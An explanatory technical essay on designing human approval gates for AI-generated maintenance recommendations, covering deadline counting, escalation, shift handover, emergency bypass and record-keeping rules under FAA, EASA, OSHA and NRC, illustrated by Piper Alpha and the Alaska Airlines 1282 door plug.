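Suppose the review of engine 2 is delayed. The sensor takes the reading at hour 12,400, on Monday at 18:00. The reviewer for this engine type is ill, and a colleague finds the request and approves the inspection on Wednesday at 06:00. By then the aircraft has flown 12 more hours. The manual's 25-hour limit starts at the reading, so 13 flight hours remain.

| | Counting from the reading | Counting from the approval (wrong) |
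|---|---|---|
| Start | Hour 12,400 | Hour 12,412 |
| Limit | Hour 12,425 | Hour 12,437 |
| Hours left on Wednesday at 06:00 | 13 | 25 |
| When the engine reaches the limit, at 8 hours a day | Thursday, about 21:00 | Saturday, about 09:00 |
| Last night on which to inspect | Wednesday | Friday |

A planner who counted from the approval could book the inspection for Friday night, when the engine would be at about hour 12,436. That is 11 hours past the manual's limit.

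Experienced staff could easily make this mistake, because the same method is correct for some other limits. Airlines' minimum equipment lists set how long an aircraft may fly with a particular item broken. According to FAA definitions quoted in *MEL Rectification Interval expiry*, a thread on a pilots' forum, a limit in flight hours runs from the moment staff defer the repair, while a limit in days excludes the day someone recorded the fault. The Nigerian regulator's *Aviation Safety Inspector Guide* (NCAA, 2023) gives the same rule for limits in days. The specimen text in EASA's *ED Decision 2014/004/R* (2014) defines the "day of discovery" as the day of the log entry, so a fault that a mechanic notices at 23:50 and writes up at 00:10 counts as discovered on the second day. The operator may also choose whether its days follow local time or UTC. US nuclear plants generally count from when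 the fault is discovered.

The reviewer should enter both the limit and the point it starts from, so that the software can calculate the deadline on the engine's hour counter. The aircraft has to land before that deadline. If the counter reads 12,422, a four-hour flight would end at hour 12,426, which is too late, so the aircraft can't depart.

### When an approval expires

An approval needs an expiry time separate from the equipment's deadline. The airline might decide that an approval for engine 2 lapses if nobody has issued a work order within 12 hours. A reviewer must then review the case again, but the engine's deadline stays at hour 12,425.

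Approval to leave the corroded pressure vessel until a shutdown in two years needs a different rule. It could expire at each scheduled measurement of the wall thickness, for example every six months. The expiry should be set in a unit that tracks how the damage builds up. Flight hours suit bearings, which wear while the engine runs, but the vessel needs calendar time because it corrodes even when idle.

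A series of short approvals can add up to a long delay. NRC's *Revision of AP1000 GTS Section 1.3, Completion Times* (2014) describes how the US nuclear regulator dealt with a version of this problem. A plant has a set time to fix each fault in a system that it needs for safe operation. If a new fault appeared as staff fixed another, the plant could in principle run indefinitely without the system ever being free of faults. The older rule prevented this by also limiting the total time, for example to 7 days for each fault and 10 days from the discovery of the first. In 2005 the NRC agreed to drop the limit on total time, on the argument that two newer oversight programmes discouraged plants from running this way and that plants would have to set their own controls on the total.

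Most operators of AI maintenance tools have no resident government inspector watching for repeated extensions, so they would do better to keep a fixed total. For engine 2, that total stays at hour 12,425, however many new requests the tool generates. Where a limit allows some flexibility, EASA's specimen text is a sensible model, providing for a one-time extension of certain repair intervals if the authority permits it.

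#### Which new readings void an approval

The aircraft may send new readings after every flight. An approval that lapsed with each of them would rarely last until the inspection, so engineers should decide in advance which changes matter. For engine 2, a new review could be necessary if:

- the debris reaches a level for which the manual sets a shorter limit
- the vibration goes above its own limit
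- expected readings fail to arrive, or a sensor that the reviewer relied on turns out to be faulty
- the manufacturer revises the manual page
- someone works on the engine's oil system

The new review should start at once. NRC's *Verification of item within a specified Completion Time* (2020) addresses a similar question. Some rules let a plant keep operating with a fault as long as it regularly verifies that something else is in order. An instructor asked whether a plant that already fails the verification may wait until the time allowed for it runs out. NRC staff answered that it may not, because the verification is the safety basis for continuing to operate. Similarly, if the vibration on engine 2 jumps at noon on Wednesday, the airline loses its reason for letting the engine fly until Thursday evening.

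However, voiding the approval must not cancel the inspection. The reviewer's decision ordered an inspection and, in effect, let the engine fly until then. If debris increases, the engine should no longer fly and the inspection is more urgent. Withdrawing the work order would make a worsening engine lose its inspection slot. The software should instead keep the inspection booked, suspend the permission to fly and ask a reviewer for a new deadline. A lower debris reading shouldn't automatically extend the deadline, because the inspection is still needed to find where the metal already in the oil came from.

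### Shift handover and Piper Alpha

A later shift often carries out work that an earlier shift approved, and may know only part of what the earlier shift knew. Such a gap in knowledge contributed to the worst accident in the history of offshore oil, the explosions and fires that destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people.

The platform had two pumps, A and B, that injected condensate (a flammable liquid, mostly propane) into the oil pipeline to shore. Pump A was out of use that day, and its maintenance involved two permits to work. A permit to work is a signed form that states what work people may do and which precautions they must take. Macleod and Richardson (2018), in *Piper Alpha*, set out what became of each:

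| | What the permits covered | What the night shift knew |
|---|---|---|
| Pump A | Maintenance on the pump, suspended overnight | The pump was out of use, and the work had not started |
| Pump A's relief valve | Removal and testing of the valve, suspended while the valve was still off | Nothing |

A relief valve releases pressure before it can burst the pipework. The day shift had taken the valve to the workshop and covered the opening with a metal plate called a blind flange. Scott and Bunn explain in the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018) that the valve was ready to go back, but the fitter had no equipment to lift it into place. He suspended the permit until the next day.

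Pump B stopped at about 21:45, and the operators couldn't restart it. As far as they knew, pump A was intact, so starting it was reasonable. Condensate then leaked from the flange, which nobody had tested under pressure, and the first explosion followed at about 22:00.

The two permits did not refer to each other. Macleod and Richardson write that the suspended permits were in the safety office, sorted by trade, so even an operator looking for pump A's permit might not have found the one for the valve. CCPS's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a US chemical engineering body's summary of the inquiry report, puts one permit in the control room and the other probably in the safety office. On either account, the operators had no single place to look. They also could not see from the pump that the valve was missing, because it belonged one floor up and about 15 metres away.

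The shifts discussed the pump at handover but not the valve, and neither the control room log nor the maintenance log mentioned it. Occidental, the company that ran the platform, had a procedure for maintenance and operations staff to inspect the site and sign off permits together. But the operators were busy with their own handover at that hour, so maintenance staff got used to signing the permit and leaving it for them.

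Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, had little physical evidence because most of the platform was on the seabed. The inquiry therefore identified the leak at the flange only as the most likely cause. It was much firmer about the permit system, finding that the procedure was inadequate, people did not comply with it, they lacked adequate training and nobody monitored it. When the energy secretary presented the report to Parliament, he said the underlying causes were failures of communication and weaknesses in management control (Hansard, 1990). In a 2018 speech, Cullen recalled that the platform had no set procedure for handovers and that staff ran the permit system "in a casual and unsafe manner".

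An AI tool with the same information as the night shift might well have recommended starting pump A, and a reviewer who saw only the pump's permit would probably have approved it. Electronic records would have solved the filing problem, but a search for "pump A" might still have missed the relief valve, which would have its own equipment number, unless an engineer had linked the two. An approval gate needs these links, and the packet for any recommendation to start a machine should list the open work on everything connected to that machine.

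The label "suspended" also reveals little about the machine's physical state. Both permits were suspended, but one pump job had not begun, while the other had left a hole in the pipework with a plate over it. The software should require whoever suspends a job to describe that state, for example "relief valve removed, opening covered, not pressure-tested, do not start". HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?*, guidance from the British safety regulator, calls for links between related permits and for staff to leave unfinished jobs in a safe state, with clear instructions for the next shift.

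At a review gate, the outgoing reviewer should hand over the open requests, the approvals nobody has acted on yet and the suspended jobs, sorted by equipment. For engine 2, the next reviewer needs to know the fixed deadline, the hangar booking and the fact that the vibration readings stopped. The incoming reviewer should take over each case by name, because accepting the whole list with one button would be little better than leaving a permit on a desk. Managers also have to give both reviewers time to talk, since Occidental's procedure failed partly because it clashed with other work.

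### When nobody answers

A request that nobody answers needs to reach someone else while there is still time to act. For engine 2, the airline could set these steps:

1. After two hours, the software alerts a second reviewer with authority over this engine type.
2. After six hours, it alerts the duty maintenance manager, who can call in a reviewer but can't make the decision.
3. At hour 12,410, a planner reserves a place in the hangar, and the staff who assign aircraft to flights learn that they may lose this one.
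4. At hour 12,425, the aircraft stays on the ground until someone has inspected the engine.

The times are illustrative, but with these steps a second reviewer would have received the request on Monday evening instead of Wednesday morning. The operator should set the times by working backwards from the deadline, because a fixed 24-hour delay could suit the pressure vessel but be far too long for the engine.

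Silence must not count as consent at any of these steps. When no reply arrives, the software can't determine whether the reviewer read the packet and had no objection, the reviewer was ill, or the request was lost in a crash. The managers of Piper Alpha treated silence as good news. According to CCPS, the person who monitored the permit system reported no problems, and managers assumed they "knew that things were going all right" without checking independently. A senior maintenance technician had raised concerns about the permits at the company's headquarters earlier that year.

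#### Why "hold" is not always safe

Holding work while a request waits can leave equipment in a dangerous state, though "hold" sounds cautious and many designers would make it the default. For example, holding a recommendation to inspect engine 2 leaves a possibly failing engine in service, and holding the repair of a fire pump leaves the site without the pump.

Piper Alpha's fire pumps show how a protective default can go wrong. Staff switched them from automatic to manual whenever divers were in the water, so that a pump could not start suddenly and suck a diver towards its inlet. Diving was so common that the pumps were on manual most of the time. An audit in 1983 had recommended ending this practice, and other platforms switched to manual only while divers were working close to the inlets. When the fire came, someone had to start the pumps by hand, but smoke and flames kept everyone away.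 The pumps might not have saved the platform anyway, since tests two months earlier had found about half of the sprinkler heads in the worst-hit module blocked.

Engineers should define the safe state for each type of equipment in advance, both for the wait and for when time runs out.

| Equipment | While the request waits | If the limit arrives without a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Engine 2 | It may fly until hour 12,425 | The aircraft stays on the ground |
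| Cooling pump with a spare | It runs, with extra vibration readings | Operators switch to the spare, then stop the pump |
| Cooling pump without a spare | It runs, with extra vibration readings | Operators shut down the process that needs cooling, then stop the pump |
| Fire pump out of service | A temporary pump takes its place | Operators stop the work that could start a fire |

The third row shows why "stop the machine" can't be the universal default either. Stopping the only cooling pump first could cause the accident the operator wants to prevent. US nuclear rules set out the whole sequence of steps in advance. In one of the NRC's examples, a plant has 7 days to repair a valve. If it misses that deadline, it must bring the reactor to hot standby within 6 hours and to cold shutdown within 36 hours, both counted from the missed deadline.

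### Withdrawing an approval

A reviewer may realise an hour after approving a recommendation that they read the wrong row of the manual, or the operator may discover that the reviewer's authorisation had lapsed. If nobody has issued a work order yet, the approval is simple to withdraw. The review service marks it as withdrawn and keeps the original record, and the work order service rejects the withdrawn approval.

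If an approval is withdrawn after the job has been issued, someone has to contact the technician, who may be working from a printed copy and would not see a status change in the database. The withdrawal should stay open on a supervisor's screen until the technician confirms it. If work has started, stopping immediately may be the worst choice, because a half-assembled pump leaves the next shift with much the same problem as on Piper Alpha. The technician should be told to bring the equipment to a safe state, describe that state in the record and then stop. If the work is already finished, the operator has to find out whether the equipment is still fit for use.

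Any authorised reviewer should be able to suspend an approval that keeps equipment running, because a mistaken suspension usually causes only a delay. But withdrawing an approved inspection needs a second person, like any other change that makes the outcome less cautious.

### Acting in an emergency without prior review

If a pump catches fire, the operator on site should stop it without waiting for a reviewer. The approval gate must never delay people who are following an emergency procedure. But an emergency bypass is also an obvious way to avoid a slow review, so it needs narrow limits.

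The route should cover only actions that bring the equipment to its defined safe state. Usually this means stopping, isolating or grounding the equipment, but for a fire pump or backup cooling system it means starting it. The route should not cover deferring a repair, lengthening a maintenance interval or returning equipment to use. The night shift on Piper Alpha was under pressure to start pump A because production depended on it, and people in that position can sincerely believe they face an emergency. Under this rule they would still have needed a review before starting the pump, and the reviewer would have had a chance to find the second permit.

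Only a logged-in person should be able to use the emergency route, never the AI process. The person states what they did and why, afterwards if necessary. A reviewer who was not involved then examines the case within a set time, such as 24 hours, and always before the equipment returns to use. The reviewer has to decide whether the action was justified and also what happens next, since stopping a pump in a hurry, for example, may have left another part of the plant without cooling. If staff use the emergency route every week, the operator should check whether ordinary reviews are too slow before accusing anyone of misusing it.

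### When the technician finds something else

Suppose the technician puts the borescope into engine 2 and finds healthy bearings and a cracked blade. The approval covers an inspection for bearing wear. It doesn't cover repairing the blade, let alone flying with it cracked. The technician should stop at a safe point, record the finding with photographs and send it to the gate as a new version of the request. The reviewer then decides using much better evidence than the original sensor reading.

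Steps added to a job without approval can be deadly, even when each seems minor. Ten months before the Piper Alpha disaster, a rigger died on the same platform. Cullen attributes the accident to the night shift improvising during a lifting job without getting an additional permit, and to a lack of information from the day shift.

In a more recent case, workers at Boeing's Renton factory had to repair rivets on a new 737 in September 2023. According to NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, they opened a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, without the required documents. They closed it the next day without the four bolts that hold it in place. The plug blew out in flight about three months after Boeing delivered the aircraft to Alaska Airlines. Manufacturing Dive reports that the workers created no removal record and that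 nobody carried out a quality inspection. The rivet repair was legitimate, but opening the plug was an extra step, and without a record of it, nothing prompted anyone to check the bolts.

A work order should list the small extra tasks technicians may do without asking, such as replacing a seal they had to remove for access. Anything else they open, remove or disconnect needs its own entry, which stays open until someone confirms the part is back in place. A change to the approved action needs a new review. The operator must have a reviewer available to answer while the machine is open, since a technician who expects to wait until morning has a strong reason to improvise.

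The technician may also find nothing wrong. The inspection is then complete, but the metal in the oil is still unexplained, so the alert should stay open until a reviewer decides what to check next.

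## What maintenance regulators require in the records

None of the main record-keeping rules for aircraft, chemical plants or nuclear plants mentions approving AI recommendations. Most are decades old, and they cover what work someone did on the equipment, when they did it and who signed for it.

The rules can still apply to an AI approval indirectly. A job that began with an AI recommendation needs the same maintenance entry as any other job, and if the entry refers to the reviewer's decision, that decision may become part of the official record. An operator may also need the decision as evidence that it met an existing requirement, such as releasing an aircraft only when there is no known dangerous fault. But when a reviewer rejects a recommendation, there is usually no job, and most of the rules then require no record.

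### What a US maintenance entry contains

The basic US rule for aircraft is 14 CFR 43.9. Its text, in eCFR's *Content, form, and disposition of maintenance, preventive maintenance, rebuilding, and alteration records*, requires an entry with:

- a description of the work, or a reference to data that the FAA accepts
- the date on which the work was completed
- the name of the person who did the work, if someone else approves it
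- the approver's signature, certificate number and kind of certificate, if the work was satisfactory

In a July 2026 notice, the FAA described maintenance documentation as the "who, what, when, where and how" of a task, but did not include "why". The notice appears in *Final Documents/Your Two Cents* (2026), a monthly list from the Aeronautical Repair Station Association (ARSA), which represents US repair stations.

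For engine 2, an entry might state that a technician did a borescope inspection under a named procedure and found no damage, followed by the date, signature and certificate number. The entry would contain everything on the list, but it would not show that the AI tool had proposed 50 flight hours, that the manual allowed 25, or that the vibration readings from two flights were missing.

In its guidance on maintenance records, the FAA (2025) wants the description to be detailed enough for a person unfamiliar with the work to understand what was done and how. Since that could fill many pages, the mechanic may refer to other documents, such as manuals, service bulletins and work orders. If a document is not in common use, the operator has to make it part of the maintenance records and keep it as long as the entry.

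This is one way a reviewer's decision can enter the official record. If the mechanic writes "inspected as ordered in DECISION-88", the decision record is a referenced document that is not in common use. The guidance mostly doesn't apply to airline maintenance programmes, but an airline could adopt the same practice. Without the reference, an investigator who starts from the inspection may never find the decision that led to it. Some operators might still prefer to leave the reference out, because the FAA also warns that insufficient records may make an aircraft's airworthiness certificate invalid, and there is more to criticise in a longer record.

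Airlines with their own continuous maintenance programmes follow a separate rule, 14 CFR 121.380, which requires them to keep all the records needed to show that they met the requirements for releasing the aircraft. Those requirements include the statement about known conditions that a mechanic signs after changing a brake. If the debris alert on engine 2 is still open when the mechanic signs, the best evidence for the statement is the reviewer's decision, which shows that someone had ordered an inspection within the manual's limit. The airline could therefore argue that the existing rule requires it to keep the decision. An FAA inspector might read the rule more narrowly, but keeping the decision anyway takes only some storage space.

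US rules require a record of one kind of negative decision. Under 14 CFR 43.11 (eCFR, *Content, form, and disposition of records for inspections*), the person "approving or disapproving" equipment for return to service after certain inspections must make an entry, so an inspector who finds an aircraft unfit must record that. The rule does not require a similar entry from a reviewer who decides that a piece of software is wrong.

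In September 2025, the FAA published a rule that combines its provisions on falsification and covers related conduct that they had missed. The rule took effect on 3 November 2025, according to ARSA (2025), and its title also covers alteration, omission and incorrect statements. If an airline shows the FAA a decision record as proof that it met a deadline, and someone has changed the recorded time of the decision, the airline should expect the FAA to treat this as seriously as a false maintenance entry. It would be unwise to assume that a voluntary record is exempt.

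### How long aviation records last

Owners and operators outside the airline programmes have to keep two groups of records under 14 CFR 91.417, which is in eCFR's *Maintenance records*.

The first group describes individual jobs. The owner keeps these records until someone repeats or supersedes the work, or for one year after the work is done. The second group describes the current state of the aircraft. It includes the total time in service, the status of parts with a limited life, the time since required overhauls, the inspection status, and compliance with airworthiness directives, which are mandatory safety orders for particular models. The owner keeps these records and passes them to the buyer when selling the aircraft. The owner must also keep any list of defects from an inspection until someone repairs them and approves the aircraft for return to service.

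The airline rule sets much the same periods. Under 14 CFR 145.219, repair stations must keep their own records for at least two years after approving an item for return to service.

Retention periods for individual jobs can be very short. If an engine flies 8 hours a day and needs an inspection every 750 flight hours, inspections are about 94 days apart. The operator can apparently discard each inspection record once the next inspection replaces it. This is reasonable for a routine inspection, since the newer result is more useful.

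The minimum retention periods for records of maintenance work are much less reasonable for records of decisions. Suppose an AI tool recommends extending an engine inspection interval from 500 to 750 hours, and a reviewer agrees. Three years later, one of the engines fails. The status records would show that its inspections were up to date, but only by the longer interval. Investigators would want to know who chose that interval and on what evidence, and those retention periods do not ensure that this information still exists.

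An operator should therefore keep a decision record for as long as the decision affects the equipment, and then for at least as long as it has to keep the records of the related work. For the corroded pressure vessel, the operator would keep the record for the two years until the shutdown, and then for at least as long as it has to keep the repair records. A decision to lengthen an inspection interval affects the equipment until someone changes the interval again or retires the last engine.

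#### Which hours count

The deadline in the engine example also depends on the FAA's definition of time in service, which runs from the moment the aircraft leaves the ground until it touches down. Many hour counters measure a different period, such as the time the electrical power is on or the engine has oil pressure. The FAA regards these readings as approximate and does not accept a counter alone as the required record.

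A counter triggered by oil pressure also counts taxiing, so it would reach 12,425 before the engine had flown that many hours. That error is on the safe side, but a more dangerous one could follow if a failed counter were replaced with one that started from zero. The FAA expects the operator to record the time in service and the counter reading when the counter is replaced. The approval software should calculate the deadline from the official time in service, and the decision record should state which figure the reviewer saw.

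### Electronic signatures under the FAA's guidance

The FAA's most useful document for the designer of a review gate is probably Advisory Circular 120-78B, *Electronic Signatures, Electronic Recordkeeping, and Electronic Manuals* (December 2024). An advisory circular is guidance that describes an acceptable way to follow the rules. This one covers signatures on documents such as maintenance logs and airworthiness releases. Its chapters on signatures and records don't mention AI.

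An electronic signature can be a sound, a symbol or a process, as long as a person attaches it to a record with the intent to sign. It doesn't have to look like handwriting. The FAA lists eight elements that make one valid, and each of them is easy to apply to a reviewer's decision:

| Element of a valid signature | In the engine example |
|---|---|
| It is unique to the signer | Two inspectors called J. Smith have different signatures |
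| The system can identify and authenticate the signer | The name comes from the reviewer's login |
| Only the signer controls it | There is no shared "duty inspector" password |
| The signer intends to sign | The button reads "sign and approve" rather than "continue" |
| Signing takes a deliberate action | Opening the packet, or letting a timer run out, doesn't count |
| The signer can't later deny having signed | The system links the login and the time to the exact content of DECISION-88 |
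| It is permanent, and any change to the information needs a new signature | A planner who moves the deadline from hour 12,425 to 12,430 needs a new signature |
| Nobody can edit a signed document | The reviewer corrects a mistake in a new entry |

Some electronic signatures use cryptography to meet several of these requirements at once. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. A trusted organisation, called a certificate authority, confirms whose key it is. The FAA considers such signatures typically the most secure but does not require them.

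The system should also notify signers that they have signed, and it should stop accepting a person's signature after they leave the company. The operator's procedures should list the documents each user may sign. The gate's list of who may approve what can also serve this purpose.

#### Signing only what the reviewer could see

The FAA wants the system to identify clearly what a signature covers, let the signer review it before signing, and apply the signature only to what the signer "is able to review".

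This condition is quite demanding for a decision about an AI recommendation. The signature for engine 2 can cover the debris readings, the manual page and the deadline, because the reviewer could see them, but not the model's internal calculations or the vibration readings from the last two flights, which never arrived. If a graph failed to load on the reviewer's screen, the software should record the failure, even if the data were in the database. Otherwise, the stored packet would contain evidence that the reviewer had no chance to examine.

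However, a reviewer who approves 30 engines with one click may well have been able to open all 30 packets, which would meet this condition. The signature would then arguably be valid for all 30 engines, even though the reviewer read none of the packets. The FAA's guidance helps to prove who signed what, but an operator needs other evidence to show that the person checked it.

#### Correcting a signed decision

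Nobody can edit a signed document, so the FAA asks for a way to correct one. It distinguishes signatures made by mistake, for example when someone has the packet for engine 1 open and thinks it is for engine 2, from correct signatures on documents that contain wrong information.

The second could easily happen with sensor data. Suppose a technician finds that the debris reading came at hour 12,398 rather than 12,400. The manual's 25-hour limit then ends at hour 12,423, two hours before the reviewer's deadline. The reviewer makes a new entry with the correct figures and signs it, and the old signature becomes invalid.

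After a correction, the old entry should stay in the system, marked as replaced. The FAA wants each signature to remain attached to the record as it stood at signing. Keeping the old entry also protects the people who acted on it. If a planner booked the hangar for hour 12,424 before the correction, only the old entry could show that the planner made no mistake.

#### What makes a record complete

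Under the FAA's guidance, a record "preserves the evidence of an event" and should contain enough information to depict it clearly. A complete record includes the type of event, when and where it took place, who was involved, and, where the rules require them, the equipment's make and model and a signature.

When someone makes a decision on a screen, it is easy to forget to record where they made it. The record should include the time zone, because the aircraft may be in Singapore, the reviewer in Chicago and the server in Ireland, and "06:00 on Wednesday" could mean three different moments. It should also include the reviewer's location if that affects what they could examine, such as whether they were in the hangar and could have looked at the engine.

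The record of a person's authority also has to make sense later. Mechanics may now write "IA" ("inspection authorization") next to their signature. According to ARSA, the FAA proposed in July 2026 to replace this authorisation with an inspection rating on the mechanic's certificate. If the change goes through, a reader in 2040 may not know what "IA" allowed someone to do. It is safer to record in words what the reviewer was authorised to decide on that day.

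The operator also needs to keep old versions of its manuals. The FAA gives several reasons for this, including accident investigation. In the engine example, the 25-hour limit came from one revision of the manual. If the manufacturer later shortened the limit to 15 hours, an investigator with only the new page might conclude that the reviewer had allowed 10 hours too many.

#### When the FAA has to agree

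The guidance is formally voluntary, but airlines have limited freedom in practice because the FAA authorises their electronic signatures and record systems. It does this through paragraph A025 of their operations specifications, the document that sets out what each operator may do. An airline that applies has to name the documents that people will sign, supply the manual that describes the process, and demonstrate how the system stops unauthorised people from signing and prevents later changes.

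If an airline wants a reviewer's electronic approval to count as a signature on a required record, it should raise this with its FAA office before building the system. If the approval is only an internal record, the airline probably doesn't need authorisation, but the eight elements are still a good design to follow.

The airline also has to tell the FAA when a software revision affects data quality or how people enter, see or access records. A redesigned review screen could require notice, but a new version of the AI model apparently would not unless it changed the records themselves. The FAA might therefore never hear of an update that made the tool's recommendations much worse.

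### The dispute over the 2026 draft change

The FAA has proposed a small change to the circular so that repair stations and maintenance technician schools would no longer need authorisation through A025. Comments were due by 26 February 2026, according to the FAA's *Clearance Record*.

On that day, ARSA and the Aircraft Electronics Association sent a joint objection. In ARSA's *Comments on Draft Advisory Circular 120-78B* (2026), they agree that repair stations don't need the authorisation, but argue that the draft still makes them seek the FAA's "acceptance" of their electronic systems, and that no regulation requires this. The rules for repair stations apply equally to paper and electronic records. In the associations' view, the FAA may penalise a record only for breaking a rule, not for differing from the agency's guidance.

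The draft gives them good reason to worry. It exempts repair stations from A025, but another paragraph lists them among the companies whose electronic systems need FAA acceptance. A third paragraph states that an electronic signature on a required repair-station record "will require" an approved or accepted system. If a record lacks one of the key elements, the FAA may question its validity, and it is then "incumbent upon" the company to correct it. Yet the first page describes conformity as voluntary, so a small repair station could hardly tell from the draft whether it may ignore an inspector's request.

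The draft cites the E-Sign Act, the federal law that makes electronic signatures valid, several times and takes its definition of a signature from it. The associations are wrong to complain that the draft doesn't mention the act.

According to ARSA's *Preventing Baseless Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*, they asked the FAA for four amendments: state that the guidance creates no duty to seek approval, accept any method that meets the regulations, delete the language about corrections, and delete the apparent requirement for an approved system behind every signature. ARSA's summary, online in November 2026, mentions no decision by the FAA.

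The dispute hardly concerns the technical content, which the associations called "valuable technical instruction." They did not challenge any of the eight elements, so a repair station that sets up a review gate can use them whoever wins. If it leaves one out, an inspector may question the record now, and a court or an accident investigator may do so later.

### European aviation

Under Part-145, EASA's rules for maintenance organisations, authorised staff may release an aircraft only after verifying that the organisation has properly carried out all the maintenance ordered and that there is no known fault that endangers flight safety. The organisation must record the details of the work and keep all records needed to prove that it met the requirements for the release. It must keep these records, and the related maintenance data, for three years from the release.

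Keeping the maintenance data helps an auditor. Three years later, the file should still contain the manual page with the 25-hour limit and the inspection record.

Part-145 also covers work that was ordered but not finished. The organisation may still release the aircraft within its approved limits, but it must state the unfinished work in the release. Once a reviewer has approved the inspection of engine 2 and a planner has issued the work order, the release must therefore mention the inspection if it isn't finished. If the reviewer rejects the recommendation, the inspection is never ordered, so the release doesn't have to mention it.

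### Process plants and nuclear plants

US plants that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals follow a safety rule from OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator. The rule's section on mechanical integrity, 29 CFR 1910.119(j), covers equipment such as pressure vessels, piping, relief valves and pumps. For each inspection or test, the plant must record the date, the name of the person who did it, the equipment's serial number or other identifier, a description of what they did, and the result. The section doesn't require a signature or set a retention period.

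For the corroded pressure vessel, the plant would have to document every wall-thickness measurement. The list covers only inspections and tests, so it doesn't include the decision to leave the vessel until a shutdown in two years. But the same section requires the plant to correct equipment that is outside its acceptable limits. The plant must do this before using the equipment further, or do it in a safe and timely manner and take measures to keep the operation safe in the meantime. If the wall is already too thin, the plant would need some record of why it could safely wait, although the rule doesn't specify one.

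Other parts of the OSHA rule come closer to requiring a reason. Before a plant changes its equipment or procedures, other than replacing like with like, it must consider the technical basis for the change and its effect on safety. An AI recommendation to inspect a vessel less often could count as such a change, particularly if the interval is part of a written procedure. The rule also requires hazard analyses, in which a team studies what could go wrong, and the plant must promptly resolve the team's recommendations and document how it did so. An AI tool isn't such a team, but a plant that already tracks these recommendations could use the same system for the AI's.

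Nuclear plants have the broadest duty. Under 10 CFR Part 50, Appendix B, Criterion XVII, a US plant must keep enough records to provide evidence of activities that affect quality. These records include operating logs, the results of reviews, inspections, tests and audits, and related information such as the qualifications of the people involved. An inspection or test record must identify the inspector or the person who recorded the data, the type of observation, the result, whether it was acceptable, and what the plant did about any deficiency. The plant must keep the records retrievable and set retention periods consistent with its other regulatory requirements.

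The phrase "results of reviews" could well cover a decision at a review gate. If an engineer rejects an AI recommendation to repair a safety-related cooling pump, the rejection is the result of a review, and it affects the quality of the plant's maintenance. The rule dates from 1970 and was not written with AI in mind, but its terms are broad. Criterion XVI also requires documentation of the cause of any significant problem and the corrective action. That documentation covers why the equipment failed, not why a reviewer made a particular decision.

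The wording may change, because in May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months. A plant should check the current text before relying on these details.

### The rules side by side

| Sector and rule | What the record must contain | Signature | Retention | Must it give the reason for a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft outside airline programmes (14 CFR 43.9 and 91.417) | The work, the completion date, who did it and who approved it | Yes, with certificate number | Until someone repeats or supersedes the work, or 1 year; status records stay with the aircraft | No |
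| US airlines (14 CFR 121.380) | Whatever shows that the airline met the requirements for release, plus the aircraft's status | Yes, on the release | Much the same | No, but a decision may help to justify a release |
| US repair stations (14 CFR 145.219) | Whatever shows compliance with the maintenance rules | Yes, on the approval for return to service | At least 2 years | No |
| EU maintenance organisations (Part-145) | Details of the work and proof that the release was justified | Authorised staff issue the release | 3 years from the release | No |
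| US process plants (29 CFR 1910.119(j)) | Date, person, equipment, description and result | No, only a name | The section sets no period | Not for inspections; other sections cover the basis for changes |
| US nuclear plants (10 CFR 50, Appendix B, Criterion XVII) | Inspector, type of observation, result, acceptability and action on deficiencies; also the results of reviews | The criterion requires identification, but no signature | The plant sets it under its other requirements | Not in general; Criterion XVI covers the cause of significant problems |

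A company that works in several sectors would not capture the reviewer's reason even if it built its approval gate around the strictest entry in each column. It would get a signed record, kept for at least three years.

### What the rules leave out

Rejected recommendations are the most serious omission. Suppose the reviewer had rejected the inspection of engine 2, and a bearing had failed at hour 12,460. Nobody would have worked on the engine, so there would be no maintenance entry, and the official record for the weeks before the failure would look the same as a healthy engine's.

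Investigators might then be unable to tell whether the AI tool had missed the fault, a crash had lost the warning, or a reviewer had seen the warning and disagreed. The first calls for a better model, the second for more reliable software, and the third perhaps for better evidence in the packet or more time for reviewers. An operator that guesses wrong could retrain its staff while the software keeps losing warnings.

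Accepting a "no action" recommendation or editing a recommendation leaves the same gap in the records. If the reviewer moves an inspection earlier than the tool proposed, the maintenance entry describes only the inspection that took place. If the tool regularly suggests deadlines that are too long and reviewers always shorten them, the records would show only inspections done on time. The rules also don't require the operator to keep the evidence the reviewer saw or the version of the AI model.

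Older rules, with good reason, don't require records of rejected ideas. A mechanic considers and dismisses many possible causes in a single shift, and writing each one down would leave little time for repairs. But a software recommendation already exists as data, so storing it with the reviewer's answer takes almost no extra work apart from entering the reason for that answer.

The stronger objection is that a stored rejection could be the most damaging document in a lawsuit after an accident, so a company's lawyers might prefer that it didn't exist. But the AI tool's supplier may have its own copy of the recommendation. Without a decision record, the operator then couldn't prove that anyone had reviewed the warning or had a sensible reason for rejecting it. The reviewer would also lose the best evidence in their own defence. AI law covers part of this gap, for instance through the logging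 duties in the EU AI Act, but operators should keep records of rejections even before the law requires it.

### The Alaska Airlines door plug

The door plug accident on Alaska Airlines flight 1282 shows what can happen when work isn't recorded. The undocumented work was rework in Boeing's factory before the airline had the aircraft, so it was not airline maintenance and 14 CFR 43.9 did not apply. The FAA's circular on electronic signatures doesn't cover manufacturing records either. But Boeing's own procedures required a record whenever workers opened the plug.

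That record would also have prompted a quality inspection, which never took place. The inspection was especially important because Boeing's procedures allowed only specific technicians to open or close these plugs, and the NTSB found that none of them was working when someone closed this one.

On 5 January 2024, the door plug separated from the aircraft as it climbed after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282*, the NTSB's final report on the accident, lists minor injuries to one flight attendant and seven passengers among the 177 people on board. Investigators told a public meeting that even one of the four bolts could have prevented the separation (Michigan Public, 2025).

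The missing record also limited the investigation. Seventeen months after the accident, federal investigators still did not know who had put the plug back, so they could not ask that person what they had known or assumed about the bolts. They never found the bolts either. The NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers.

Better electronic signatures would not have helped, because there was no document to sign. The same could happen at a review gate if a planner changed an inspection deadline directly in the maintenance management system. The decision records would all be valid and complete, but the change would not appear in them. To find such cases, the operator has to start from the equipment's maintenance schedule. It can list every deadline and interval that changed during the week, look for the decision behind each change,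 and investigate any change without one.

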